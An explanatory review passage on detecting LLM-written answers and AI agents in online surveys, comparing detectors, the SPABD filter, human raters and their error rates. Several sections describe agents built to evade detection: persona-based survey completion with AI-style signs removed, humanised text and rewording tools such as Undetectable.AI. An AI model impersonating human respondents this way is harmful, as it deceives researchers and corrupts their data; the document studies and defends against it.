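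In *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), Prolific's chief executive calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now. Leib Litman, a psychologist who co-founded the rival platform CloudResearch, broadly agrees. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, he compares an agent that takes its maker's own survey to someone taking money from a piggy bank rather than a bank vault. Westwood acknowledges in the same article that people who rush through surveys for the money are probably still the most common problem.

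Litman also has evidence that people can look like bots. Between 2018 and 2023, he and his colleagues studied MTurk workers with a record of poor answers. When they showed these workers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that real people were using such accounts. That work mostly predates today's agents, but it is a good reason not to assume that every strange respondent is a machine.

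The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Typing and pasting tests detect both people who paste from ChatGPT and agents that paste, while Prolific's detector looks for agents. A platform can therefore have many respondents with suspicious typing and hardly any agents. Prolific's own study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, also found evidence of people using LLMs, particularly for open-ended or difficult questions.

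Zhang and colleagues, who belong to neither camp, found that on their typing test alone, 1.5% of Prolific respondents failed, compared with 5.4% on CloudResearch's Connect, 11.8% on a Qualtrics panel and 37% on MTurk. These figures support Prolific's view of its own platform but are less reassuring about some others. We can't tell from them how many of the failures were agents rather than people pasting.

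The same team tested whether better agents might be going undetected. They gave commercial agents an extended version of Westwood's instructions, and their tests detected every run in which the agent worked alone. When a person helped the agent, the tests detected between 67% and 100% of runs, depending on the product. An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that the tests never detected, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while the survey paid $1.

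At those prices, nobody would use that agent to earn money from surveys. This is a better argument against there being many undetected agents than a low detection rate, because an agent that passes every test would not be counted in that rate. But the argument depends on the price of running a model, and it doesn't apply to someone willing to pay to influence a poll.

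## Trained detectors and patterns across a respondent's answers

Logs of typing and pasting exist only if a researcher set them up before the survey began, so anyone checking a finished dataset usually has just the text. Detectors of machine-written text can classify it without the reference set that embedding distance and n-gram overlap need, because they rely on traits that LLM-written text tends to have whatever the question was.

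### How predictable the words are

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. LLMs mostly choose tokens with a high probability, and a second model will usually rate those tokens as probable too. The simplest detector therefore runs a text through a scoring model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

log-likelihood = (1 / *n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

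Suppose the scoring model gives the four words of "to reduce air pollution" probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.99. The words of "so kids can breathe" get 0.05, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2, for an average of −2.70. A cut-off of −2 would flag only the first phrase as LLM-written, although many people would write it. The scoring model can be small and need not be the one the respondent used. Saha and colleagues, for example, used LLaMA-3-8B.

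Some positions in a sentence are hard to predict whoever is writing, and Fast-DetectGPT corrects for this. At each position, it works out the log-probability that a token drawn at random from the scoring model would have on average (μ) and how much that value varies (σ²):

score = Σ (log *p* − μ) / √(Σ σ²)

A high score means the words are more probable than words sampled from the scoring model would typically be. The older DetectGPT estimates something similar by replacing parts of the text and checking whether the text becomes less probable.

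Binoculars uses two related language models. It divides how improbable the text is under one model by how improbable the other model's predictions at the same positions are under that first model. A low ratio suggests that an LLM wrote the text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) used a cut-off of 0.85.

### Classifiers trained on survey answers

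A supervised classifier learns to distinguish human from LLM-written text using labelled examples. It can be very accurate when those examples answer the same question as the new texts. Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026), in *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an older language model often adapted for classifying texts, on three questions from a German survey about same-gender partnerships. For each question they collected 800 answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, half written for a persona with a given age, gender, education and party preference. The other answers came from a survey on Facebook in early 2024. On answers held back from training, precision was 0.97 to 0.99 and the true positive rate 0.97 to 1.0.

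Gemini wrote half of those test answers, so the measured precision is higher than it would be in a survey with a smaller share of LLM-written answers. On the question about adoption, the figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the Facebook answers. At that rate, if 4% of answers were LLM-written, its precision would be about 67%. The Facebook answers were written after ChatGPT's release, so the team labelled them "unclear" rather than human, and some of the apparent false positives may have been LLM-written.

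A bigger problem is that the classifier learned to treat some casual German as a sign of Gemini. All of the prompts asked Gemini to behave like a survey participant and keep the answer short, and it often replied in casual German. The token "is", a colloquial spelling of "ist", was among the strongest indicators of Gemini. A respondent who pastes only the question into a chatbot would probably get standard German, which the classifier might miss. *Identifying Bots Through LLM-Generated Text in Open Narrative Responses* (2026), the group's article from January, presents the method as a proof of concept. Xu and Malkin point out that the method needs fairly long narrative answers and a newly trained model for each question.

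NORC, a survey research organisation, built a detector meant for many surveys. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Survey Responses*, Sepulvado, Lerner and colleagues (2024) trained it on conventional text statistics instead of using an LLM. The human answers came from NORC's AmeriSpeak panel, and the LLM answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question was about the most important policy issues and the other was about AI. The detector was right 99% of the time on answers of this kind.

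On a technical medical survey, accuracy fell to between the upper 80s and the mid-90s in percentage terms, depending on the question, and precision was at most 85.7%. Several commercial detectors, which NORC didn't name, were only 50 to 75% accurate on the same answers.

In *Detecting AI-Generated Survey Responses*, Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025) found that the people the NORC detector mistook for LLMs wrote answers averaging 49 words, compared with 9 for people it classified correctly. They also used harder language and repeated more of the question. The detector misclassified about 2% of respondents with postgraduate degrees, twice the rate for other groups. Deleting flagged answers would therefore remove some of the fullest answers in the dataset. If LLMs wrote 1% of the answers, a detector that caught nearly all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of human answers would be correct in only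 about half of its flags.

### Asking an LLM to judge

It takes even less effort to show an answer to an LLM and ask whether AI wrote it. Zhang, Katoh and Pei did this with four OpenAI models, using the six surveys from their similarity test and a seventh, from March 2021, about smart-home devices. Flags on the four surveys from 2021 are again almost certainly false positives:

| Judge | Lowest share flagged in a 2021 survey | Highest share flagged in a 2021 survey | Average, four surveys from 2021 | Average, three later surveys |
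|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.18% | 13.91% | 6.16% | 30.55% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.79% | 22.81% | 9.93% | 38.61% |
| GPT-4o | 32.94% | 58.52% | 41.20% | 55.94% |
| GPT-4 | 35.88% | 56.02% | 42.25% | 53.66% |

The averages give every survey equal weight. All four models did worst on the smart-home survey, which supplied more than half of the 2021 answers. Counting each answer equally raises the false positive rate to 9.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47.8% for GPT-4.

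The estimate that roughly 30% of later answers were AI-generated includes GPT-3.5 Turbo's false positives. If the model caught every LLM-written answer and wrongly flagged 6.16% of the human ones, the true rate would be 26%. With the false positive rate from the smart-home survey, it would be 19%. If the model missed some LLM-written answers, the true rate would be higher than these figures.

The judges' results also conflicted. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 48.71% of answers in the 2023 energy survey, far more than in any survey from 2021. GPT-4 flagged 32.08%, less than in any of the 2021 surveys.

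### Why short text limits every detector

Each word is weak evidence, and a short answer has few words. Suppose a single word separates LLM-written from human text by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and each word is independent evidence. Over *n* words the gap grows to 0.2 × √*n*. At 400 words the gap is 4 standard deviations and the AUROC is above 0.99. At 25 words the gap is 1 standard deviation, which gives the AUROC of 0.76 and the 26% true positive rate from the earlier bell-curve example.

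Detectors respond to short text in different ways. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), cutting texts to 50 words reduced the share of machine text that Fast-DetectGPT caught from 72% to 32%, while its false positive rate stayed at 1%. Binoculars hardly changed. RADAR, a supervised classifier, seemed to improve, as its detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts at that length. A researcher who saw only the flags on an unlabelled survey could not tell which of these had happened.

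People and LLMs sometimes write the same answer, which also limits how well any detector can separate their text. The total variation distance (TV) between human and LLM answers is the largest gap between true and false positive rates that any detector reading the text could achieve. TV is 0 if LLMs give each possible answer as often as people do, and 1 if people and LLMs never give the same answer.

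By this definition, a filter's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV. The AUROC equals the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, inside a square with sides of length 1. The best conceivable curve starts at a height of TV and rises diagonally until it reaches 1. It leaves out a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)² / 2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

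Asked why they changed banks, LLMs might give a stock reason 60% of the time and people 30%, with nothing else in the wording to distinguish them. TV is then 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and the upper bound on AUROC is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. The best filter flags every stock reason and has an AUROC of 0.65, which is lower because even the best filter may not reach the bound. If 4% of the answers were LLM-written, about 8% of the answers it flagged would be LLM-written.

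Using several answers from each respondent can raise the limit on how well a detector separates LLM users from other respondents. Suppose a survey has five such questions, and each respondent uses an LLM for all of them or for none. If the answers are independent, 34% of LLM users would give a stock reason in at least four of the five answers, compared with 3% of people who write unaided. Flagging these respondents would give a precision of 31% if 4% of all respondents are LLM users.

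| Answers per respondent | TV | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

In practice the gain is probably smaller, since someone who gives one stock answer is likely to give another.

### Commercial detectors on passages under 50 words

In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) found the automatic detectors of the time unusable on questionnaires. Some newer detectors are much better, at least on other kinds of text.

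The best independent evidence on short passages comes from Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including reviews, blogs and news, and had four LLMs write passages on the same topics at similar lengths. About 160 of the human texts had fewer than 50 words. Combining the genres and models gives these approximate rates for the short passages:

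| Detector | LLM-written passages caught | Human passages wrongly flagged | Precision at 4% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98% | 1.2% | 77% |
| GPTZero | 91% | 2.4% | 61% |

A third product, Originality.ai, did not score some passages because they were too short. An open-source classifier trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, wrongly flagged 29% to 49% of human passages, depending on the genre.

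Pangram's makers train it on human texts paired with closely matching LLM-written ones, so it must learn to tell them apart by something other than topic. Its AUROC on short passages was 0.96 or higher for every genre and model. By the bound above, an AUROC of 0.96 requires a TV of at least 0.72, so human and LLM-written short reviews or blog posts must differ considerably. An ordinary survey answer can therefore also contain enough evidence if it has a few dozen words and the LLM wasn't imitating a particular person, but an answer like "To save money" is too short.

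Several things made the test easier than detecting LLM-written answers in a survey. In their main comparison, Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off using the same texts they tested it on. For restaurant reviews, Pangram's cut-off was about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which nobody would pick without labelled examples. If they set the cut-offs for short passages the same way, error rates on new text would be higher than reported. At least one short "LLM-written" passage was a refusal to write jokes about people with dwarfism, which is easy to identify as LLM output. The test texts also varied more in genre than answers to a single question would.

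More recent tests confirm the ranking but don't use survey answers either. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982, ahead of GPTZero at 0.909 and Originality.ai at 0.897. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of all three detectors on passages of about 500 words. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 495 human passages, and all three detectors caught at least 99% of text from a basic prompt. When the LLM was given five samples of an author's writing to imitate, the detectors missed 10 to 18% of its text. Survey answers are much shorter than these passages, so a detector has fewer words in which to find flaws in an imitation.

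### Three old surveys, filled in again by LLMs

Wang and colleagues tested detectors on actual survey questions in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. Their benchmark, ASURRE, came out in September 2026 and starts from three surveys that predate 2020:

| Survey | Year | Open-ended questions | Median words per respondent, all answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* survey of PhD students | 2019 | 6 | 26 |
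| Springer Nature survey on researchers' use of social media | 2017 | 7 | 9 |
| Open Sourcing Mental Illness (OSMI) survey of technology workers | 2017–18 | 10 | 45 |

The researchers then simulated three ways of using an LLM. For revision, the model received a person's answer and polished it without changing the meaning. For full generation, it received only the question and an instruction to answer like a researcher quickly completing the survey. Gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each did both tasks.

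In the third and by far the most elaborate method, agentic completion, a model read everything a real respondent had written and wrote a profile covering the person's mood, command of English, typical mistakes, main themes and usual answer length. A new session of Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the profile, but not the original answers, and filled in the survey question by question. It could see its own earlier answers and skip questions. A final step removed typical signs of AI style and added some informality.

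The agent had four versions. One used only the portrait, one had to skip certain questions, one had length limits, and one combined both restrictions.

Most detectors score one text at a time, so Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of each respondent's answers. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the surveys and the models or versions of the agent:

| Detector | Full generation | Revision | Agentic completion |
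|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DetectGPT | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Binoculars | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| RADAR | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

On full generation, the two best detectors for each survey had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.93. These scores are far better than chance, but they are for a respondent's answers taken together, so single answers would presumably be harder to classify. The results also depend on which model wrote the text. On the OSMI survey, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.87 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.63 for Gemini 3 Flash.

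The near-chance results on agents are more worrying than the weak results on revised answers, because giving the model a person to imitate was enough to make the best text detectors almost useless.

RADAR's scores are below 0.5 because it tended to rate human answers as more machine-like than LLM-written ones. Reversing its ratings would make it somewhat useful here, but a researcher would need labelled answers to know that. Its poor results are consistent with its many false positives on 50-word texts. The benchmark doesn't include Pangram or any other commercial detector, so it doesn't show how well they would perform on agents' answers.

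### SPABD and its four cues

The agents' individual answers looked human, but their sets of answers were too regular. People wrote a paragraph about one question and "No." to the next, or skipped it. Wang and colleagues turned this into a filter called SPABD, which computes four cues for each respondent:

- the number of words in the shortest answer, which tends to be higher for agents
- the variation in answer length (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which tends to be lower
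- the average cosine similarity between each answer and its question, which tends to be higher
- the number of questions answered, which tends to be higher

The researcher needs a few answer sets from the same survey that people are known to have written, by default five. For each cue *c*, SPABD takes the median μ of those five values and the median distance from it, σ. It then measures how far a new respondent *r* lies from the median in the direction typical of agents, and keeps the largest result:

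score(*r*) = max over *c* of [ sign(*c*) × (*c*(*r*) − μ) / σ ]

The sign is −1 for variation in length and +1 for the other cues. Medians keep one odd respondent among the five from distorting the comparison. In this example, the five people are invented, and the new respondent has the median values of the unrestricted agents on the PhD survey:

| Cue | Five known people | μ | σ | New respondent | Result |
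|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest answer | 1, 2, 2, 3, 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Variation in length | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| Similarity to question | 0.15, 0.20, 0.23, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Questions answered | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |

The respondent's score is 4.0. A known human respondent whose shortest answer has six words, and who is otherwise unremarkable, gets the same score because conscientious people's answers look a bit like those of agents.

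Across the three surveys, SPABD had these average AUROCs. The comparison is with whichever existing detector did best in each setting, a choice that one can make only in hindsight:

| Version of the agent | Best existing detector | SPABD |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait only | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Must skip some questions | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Limited length | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Both restrictions | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.75 |

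At a false positive rate of 5%, SPABD caught 27.7% of the agents, while the best existing detectors caught 12.0%. On the social media survey, where respondents wrote the least, the existing detectors did better, catching 15.3% compared with SPABD's 10.5%.

SPABD's question–answer similarity is an embedding measure, like the ones that failed as filters, but it compares answers with the question, which the researcher has, rather than with a guess at what a chatbot would write. SPABD averages the similarity over several answers and uses five people who took the same survey to establish a normal value. On the social media survey, the median similarity was 0.17 for people and 0.38 for unrestricted agents.

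Similarity is still unreliable on its own. On the OSMI survey the direction reversed, and people had a higher median similarity (0.42) than agents (0.36). SPABD keeps only the largest of its four cue results, so an agent with unusually low similarity can still get a high score from another cue. Averaging the four would let the reversed cue cancel some of that evidence. But SPABD can still falsely flag people with high similarity.

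Much of the success on the OSMI survey probably came from the number of questions answered. People typically answered 2 of the 10 questions, while unrestricted agents answered all of them. Many of those questions ask for details of a conversation about mental health that a respondent may never have had. Paid surveys often require an answer to every question, which would make this cue useless.

Five known people are also too few to choose a cut-off. Wang and colleagues calculated the cut-off that gives a 5% false positive rate from the labels of the whole test set, which a researcher with a new survey doesn't have. Ranking respondents and reading the top of the list is more realistic. When agents made up 5% of respondents, about 29% of the ten highest-ranked were agents, compared with 67% when agents made up half.

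SPABD tolerates some mistakes in its reference group. Replacing one of the group's five people with an AI lowered the average AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.73. Drawing all five from a different survey lowered the average to 0.65, and the AUROC fell below chance in some settings. The average was 0.66 with only half of the open-ended questions.

Detectors based on predictable wording can flag people who write in a second language more often than native speakers. SPABD didn't show this bias on the PhD survey, where it flagged 0.6% of non-native speakers and 2.4% of native speakers. The researchers still recommend reviewing flagged respondents by hand instead of excluding them or withholding their pay.

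### One worker across many surveys

Agents in ASURRE fill in the whole survey, but the ChatGPT users Sehgal and colleagues observed mostly asked for help with parts of a study. Of the assisted submissions, 40% contained a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the others, the time from first to last message was typically 29% of the time spent on the study. If one answer in six is LLM-written, a respondent's average detector score will hardly change, and the other five answers will still vary in length. In 42.5% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied no free-form answers, only responses such as choices and ratings, which text detectors can't check.

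Because 5% of workers accounted for 64% of assisted submissions, Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine quality signals across studies. This could make even a mediocre filter informative. A filter with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag a worker who submits LLM-written answers in 12 of 100 studies about 14 times, compared with 5 times for someone who never uses a model. If false positives were independent, fewer than one non-user in a thousand would be flagged 14 or more times.

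False flags on the same person's answers in different studies are unlikely to be independent. A person who writes long, formal answers, like the people whom NORC's detector misclassified, will probably do so in study after study and be falsely flagged each time. Before using counts of flags, a platform would need to know how often they single out workers who write that way without an LLM.

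## Labelling by human readers

People have to review the answers that a filter flags, which only helps if they can recognise LLM-written text. Researchers also use readers' labels to train detectors and test filters, so labelling mistakes can affect later results.

### A labelling procedure

A careful procedure has six steps:

1. Have several current models answer the survey question under different prompts. The raters read these answers first, ideally alongside human answers from before ChatGPT.
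2. Shuffle the survey answers and hide the platform, completion times, paste records and filter scores, which could influence the raters. Mix in some answers of known origin.
3. Write a rubric that describes each sign of human or LLM authorship, gives examples, and explains what to do when signs conflict.
4. Have at least two people rate every answer independently, preferably on a scale instead of with a yes or no.
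5. Compute their agreement before they discuss anything.
6. Settle disagreements by discussion or with a third rater, or keep the disputed answers as a separate category.

The answers of known origin in step 2 matter most, because only they show how often each rater is wrong. A rater who makes no mistakes on 300 known human answers probably has a false positive rate below 1%. After no mistakes on only 50, the rate could still be about 6%.

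Agreement is usually reported as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all their ratings:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two raters read 100 answers. Both mark the same 6 as LLM-written, each marks 2 more that the other doesn't, and they agree that the remaining 90 are human. They disagree on 4 answers, so the observed disagreement is 0.04. Their 200 ratings include 16 "LLM" and 184 "human", and two ratings drawn at random would differ with a probability of 2 × (16/200) × (184/199) = 0.148. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.148 = 0.73, even though the raters agree on 96% of the answers. (With a five-point scale, researchers can use a version that treats 1 versus 5 as a worse disagreement than 4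 versus 5.)

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. But alpha doesn't measure accuracy. In the example, at least four ratings must be wrong because the raters disagreed on four answers, and the six answers they both marked could all be human.

At the Pew Research Center, two reviewers independently coded the quality of 300 open-ended answers and reached an alpha of 0.85. The researchers then coded 900 more and treated all 1,200 codes as ground truth. That is reasonable for quality, because a reader can see whether an answer is nonsense or off topic. Authorship, however, depends on how the respondent produced the answer, which the text may not show.

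### What readers notice

Readers can use signs that embedding distance and n-gram overlap mostly miss, such as register (how formal or casual the language is). In the study by Lebrun and colleagues, people explained whether they would buy a $5,000 used car that a sales robot offered for $700. One person suspected "being swindled". The AI-generated counterpart was oddly formal for the subject, beginning "My position regarding Salesbot offering a different pricing strategy".

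LLMs can easily fake register, however. Höhne and colleagues show an answer in which Gemini, writing as a persona, shortened German words as people do in speech and wrote that a child needs a mother and a father. A reader who expects LLMs to sound polite and neutral would probably think a person wrote it.

Readers can also count the points an answer makes. Xu and Malkin had two researchers code the answers about drone recordings by theme. Suspected LLM users typically mentioned four themes, while other participants typically mentioned one. Many of the other participants said only that they wanted their data deleted. Part of this difference comes from length, since the suspected LLM users also wrote more.

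Readers get more clues when they see everything a respondent wrote. Someone may write "idk its fine" in one box and three balanced sentences in the next, or mention living alone and later describe a husband's opinion. In Xu and Malkin's tests of browser agents, Claude filled in the optional comment box in 6 of its 35 completed surveys, often with effusive praise for the questionnaire. Most people skipped the box or wrote very little.

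Models can invent personal anecdotes, so an anecdote is not reliable evidence of a human author. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to identify AI-generated self-presentations. Their accuracy was 50 to 52%, about the same as guessing.

### Forty-nine answers with familiar stories

In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025) used structure as their main clue that an answer was AI-generated. They ran two surveys in 2025, one of software practitioners and one of low-income software engineering students in the Global South. While coding the answers, two researchers kept feeling that they had read them before.

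A participant in South Africa described fixing a bug in a JavaScript function, and one in the United States described converting data to another format. Both answers started with "while working on a", named a project and a problem, explained how ChatGPT had helped, and finished with a reflection. A reader can recognise this shared outline, but embedding distance and n-gram overlap might not have matched the two answers, because the tasks and most of the wording differed.

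The researchers independently marked suspicious answers, discussed their differences and settled on 49. They then ran these through a commercial detector from Scribbr:

| Detector's verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| 100% AI-generated | 38 |
| Partly AI-generated (14% to 78%) | 4 |
| 0% AI-generated | 7 |

De Souza Santos and colleagues kept all 49 as falsified or AI-generated, partly because some of the seven closely resembled the others in structure. The detector's results could therefore support the readers' suspicions but not overturn them. The detector also checked only answers that the readers already suspected, so nobody can tell whether it would have flagged many of the remaining answers too, or which LLM-written answers the readers missed.

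Some of the similarity may have come from the surveys. Three students described a low-income background, then an obstacle such as poor internet access. But the survey had recruited low-income students and asked about their motivations and academic challenges, so many genuine answers would mention both. The nearly identical order and phrasing are better evidence of LLM use than the shared subject. Even so, some students may have used an LLM to revise a true story rather than invent one.

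### Two raters and a set of paste records

Xu and Malkin could compare readers' judgements with evidence from outside the text. Two researchers rated each participant's responses on three five-point scales. Their agreement (alpha) was .718 for the likelihood of LLM use, .629 for polish and .470 for detail. They agreed less about polish and detail than about LLM use, even though polish and detail seem more objective.

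The raters suspected 17.9% of participants, and the rules based on pasting and admissions had flagged 80.0% of those suspects. The rules had not flagged the other six suspects, and the raters accepted 11 flagged participants as human. These numbers don't fit a total of 199 participants. If six people are 20% of the suspects, there were 30 suspects, or 15.1% of 199. But if the raters accepted only 11 of the 46 flagged participants, they must have suspected the other 35.

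All the figures do fit if the raters reached a verdict on only 168 people. The other 31 may have had an average rating of exactly 3, the middle of the scale. That would give these counts:

| | Raters suspected an LLM | Raters thought human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rules | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 127 | 133 |
| Total | 30 | 138 | 168 |

On this reconstruction, the raters suspected 69% of the flagged participants and 4.5% of the others. If the rules were always right and 4% of respondents used an LLM, 39% of the raters' suspicions would be correct, compared with 16% for tab switching. However, the raters were undecided about 11 flagged participants.

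The rules also make mistakes, so the raters may have been right about some of the 17 people whom they classified differently from the rules. The team had inspected all the data by hand to devise the rules, so the raters may have already known the paste records, which would make the comparison too favourable.

Xu and Malkin report that most of the people the raters wrongly suspected were on Prolific and most of the LLM users they missed were on MTurk. Xu and Malkin attribute this to differences in data quality. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the unflagged participants came from Prolific and nearly all the flagged ones from MTurk, so the same pattern would appear even if the raters were equally good on both platforms.

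### Readers tested on known authors

Lebrun and colleagues ran an early test on texts of known origin in 2023. They took the ten longest human answers from the car-buying study and had ChatGPT write ten counterparts from the same information. They then ran ChatGPT's text through Undetectable.AI, a tool that rewords text to evade detectors. Forty-two students, mostly in computer science, judged all 20 texts and were right 76% of the time.

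That accuracy would not be enough for a survey, because the students wrongly called 87 of 420 human texts (21%) AI-generated. They also knew that some texts came from an AI. Differences in reading level may have made the task easier. The researchers had set Undetectable.AI to a "University" reading level, and the AI texts were much harder to read than the human ones, which an 11-year-old could follow.

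Readers were also more likely to mistake longer human texts for LLM output. Each additional word lowered the odds of recognising a human author by about 6%, although with only ten human texts this could reflect a few unusual ones. NORC's detector also wrongly flagged people who wrote more than most.

In later studies, readers' accuracy ranges from chance level to fairly good. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, expert graders correctly identified the source of 36 of 68 essay-style medical answers. Readers in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* did much better, wrongly attributing human answers to chatbots in only 6 of 160 judgements, but they missed 48 of 160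 chatbot answers.

News readers did no better than the lecturers. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between their ratings of human-written and machine-generated news. This held for all six models tested, including small ones that can run on a personal computer.

### Why frequent users of LLMs read better

Experience with LLMs may explain much of this variation. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer first gave five people 60 articles to label. Four rarely or never used LLMs for writing and did little better than chance. The fifth edited LLM-generated text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then found four more people with similar experience, who did nearly as well without any training.

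All five experts then judged four new batches of 60 articles. Across all five batches, their majority vote misclassified only one of 300 articles, so the original result was not just luck.

The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought that people made fewer grammatical mistakes than models. They rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5, nearly as high as the experts' 4.4, so asking raters how sure they are is a poor way to choose them.

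The next table compares readers in the studies with known authors. Its last column assumes that LLMs wrote 4% of the answers and that the error rates carry over to a survey:

| Readers | LLM-written texts caught | Human texts wrongly marked | Precision at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Lebrun and colleagues | 73% | 21% | 13% |
| Lecturers, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Graders, *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance* | 45% | 44% | 4% |
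| Readers, *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* | 70% | 4% | 44% |
| Inexperienced readers, Russell and colleagues | 57% | 52% | 4% |
| Experts' average on the first batch, Russell and colleagues | 93% | 3% | 54% |

A precision of 4% is no better than picking answers at random would give. Even a typical expert working alone would be wrong in nearly half of their accusations. The majority vote flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, but its actual false positive rate could still be about 2%. At that rate, about a third of the survey answers it flagged would be human-written.

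These figures probably overstate how well the experts would judge survey answers. The experts read whole articles of up to 1,000 words, with introductions, conclusions and quotations. A 12-word answer about drone recordings is too short to contain most of the signs they used.

Training can help, though the results vary. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, training in earlier work on GPT-3 raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 native speakers of Czech saw pairs of texts and picked the one they thought was human. Those told after each choice whether they were right improved significantly and became better at judging their own ability. However, picking between two texts is easier than judging one, because the reader knows that exactly one is human, which someone labelling a survey doesn't know.

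### Readers compared with automatic filters

Russell and colleagues also ran automatic detectors on their articles. The table shows the share of AI-generated articles that each method caught, for two models and for a version in which the researchers prompted o1-Pro to make its text seem more human:

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-Pro | Humanised o1-Pro | Human articles wrongly flagged, all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
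| Majority of five experts | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| The weakest expert | 87% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 77% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 73% | 7% | 1.3% |

The weakest expert caught every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but missed almost all of those by o1-Pro. This person had relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. Another expert, who had never used Claude, mislabelled 30% of the human-written articles in the batch with Claude's as AI-written. A rater who did well on older models may therefore do badly on newer ones, so researchers should test raters on new models before each survey.

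Several raters provide some protection because they may not all fail at once, whereas a filter with fixed rules makes the same errors until someone updates it. But all of the models in the table date from 2024, so the experts' near-perfect score doesn't show how they would do in December 2026.

Russell and colleagues compiled the experts' explanations into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o, but this was not enough to replace the experts. The model caught 97 to 100% of the unedited articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 3% of the humanised ones. It also wrongly flagged about 9 to 11% of human articles, far more than the experts did.

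Readers cost much more than most filters. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, or $15 to $30 an hour, for a verdict with a written explanation. Short answers take less time. At two a minute, one person needs a little over eight hours to read 1,000 answers, so five people need about 42 hours in total, which costs $625 to $1,250 at the same hourly pay. This is affordable for one survey but not for checking every submission on a large platform. Readers cost less if they check only the answers a filter flags, but then they can't catch LLM-written answers that the filter missed.

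### When the label is the mistake

Many survey researchers have no ground truth and compare filters with a reader's labels instead. A good filter can then seem to fail. Suppose LLMs wrote 40 of 1,000 answers, and a reader catches 70% of those and wrongly marks 4% of the human ones, about as well as the readers of the retina answers:

| | Marked by the reader | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
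| LLM-written | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Human | 38 | 922 | 960 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

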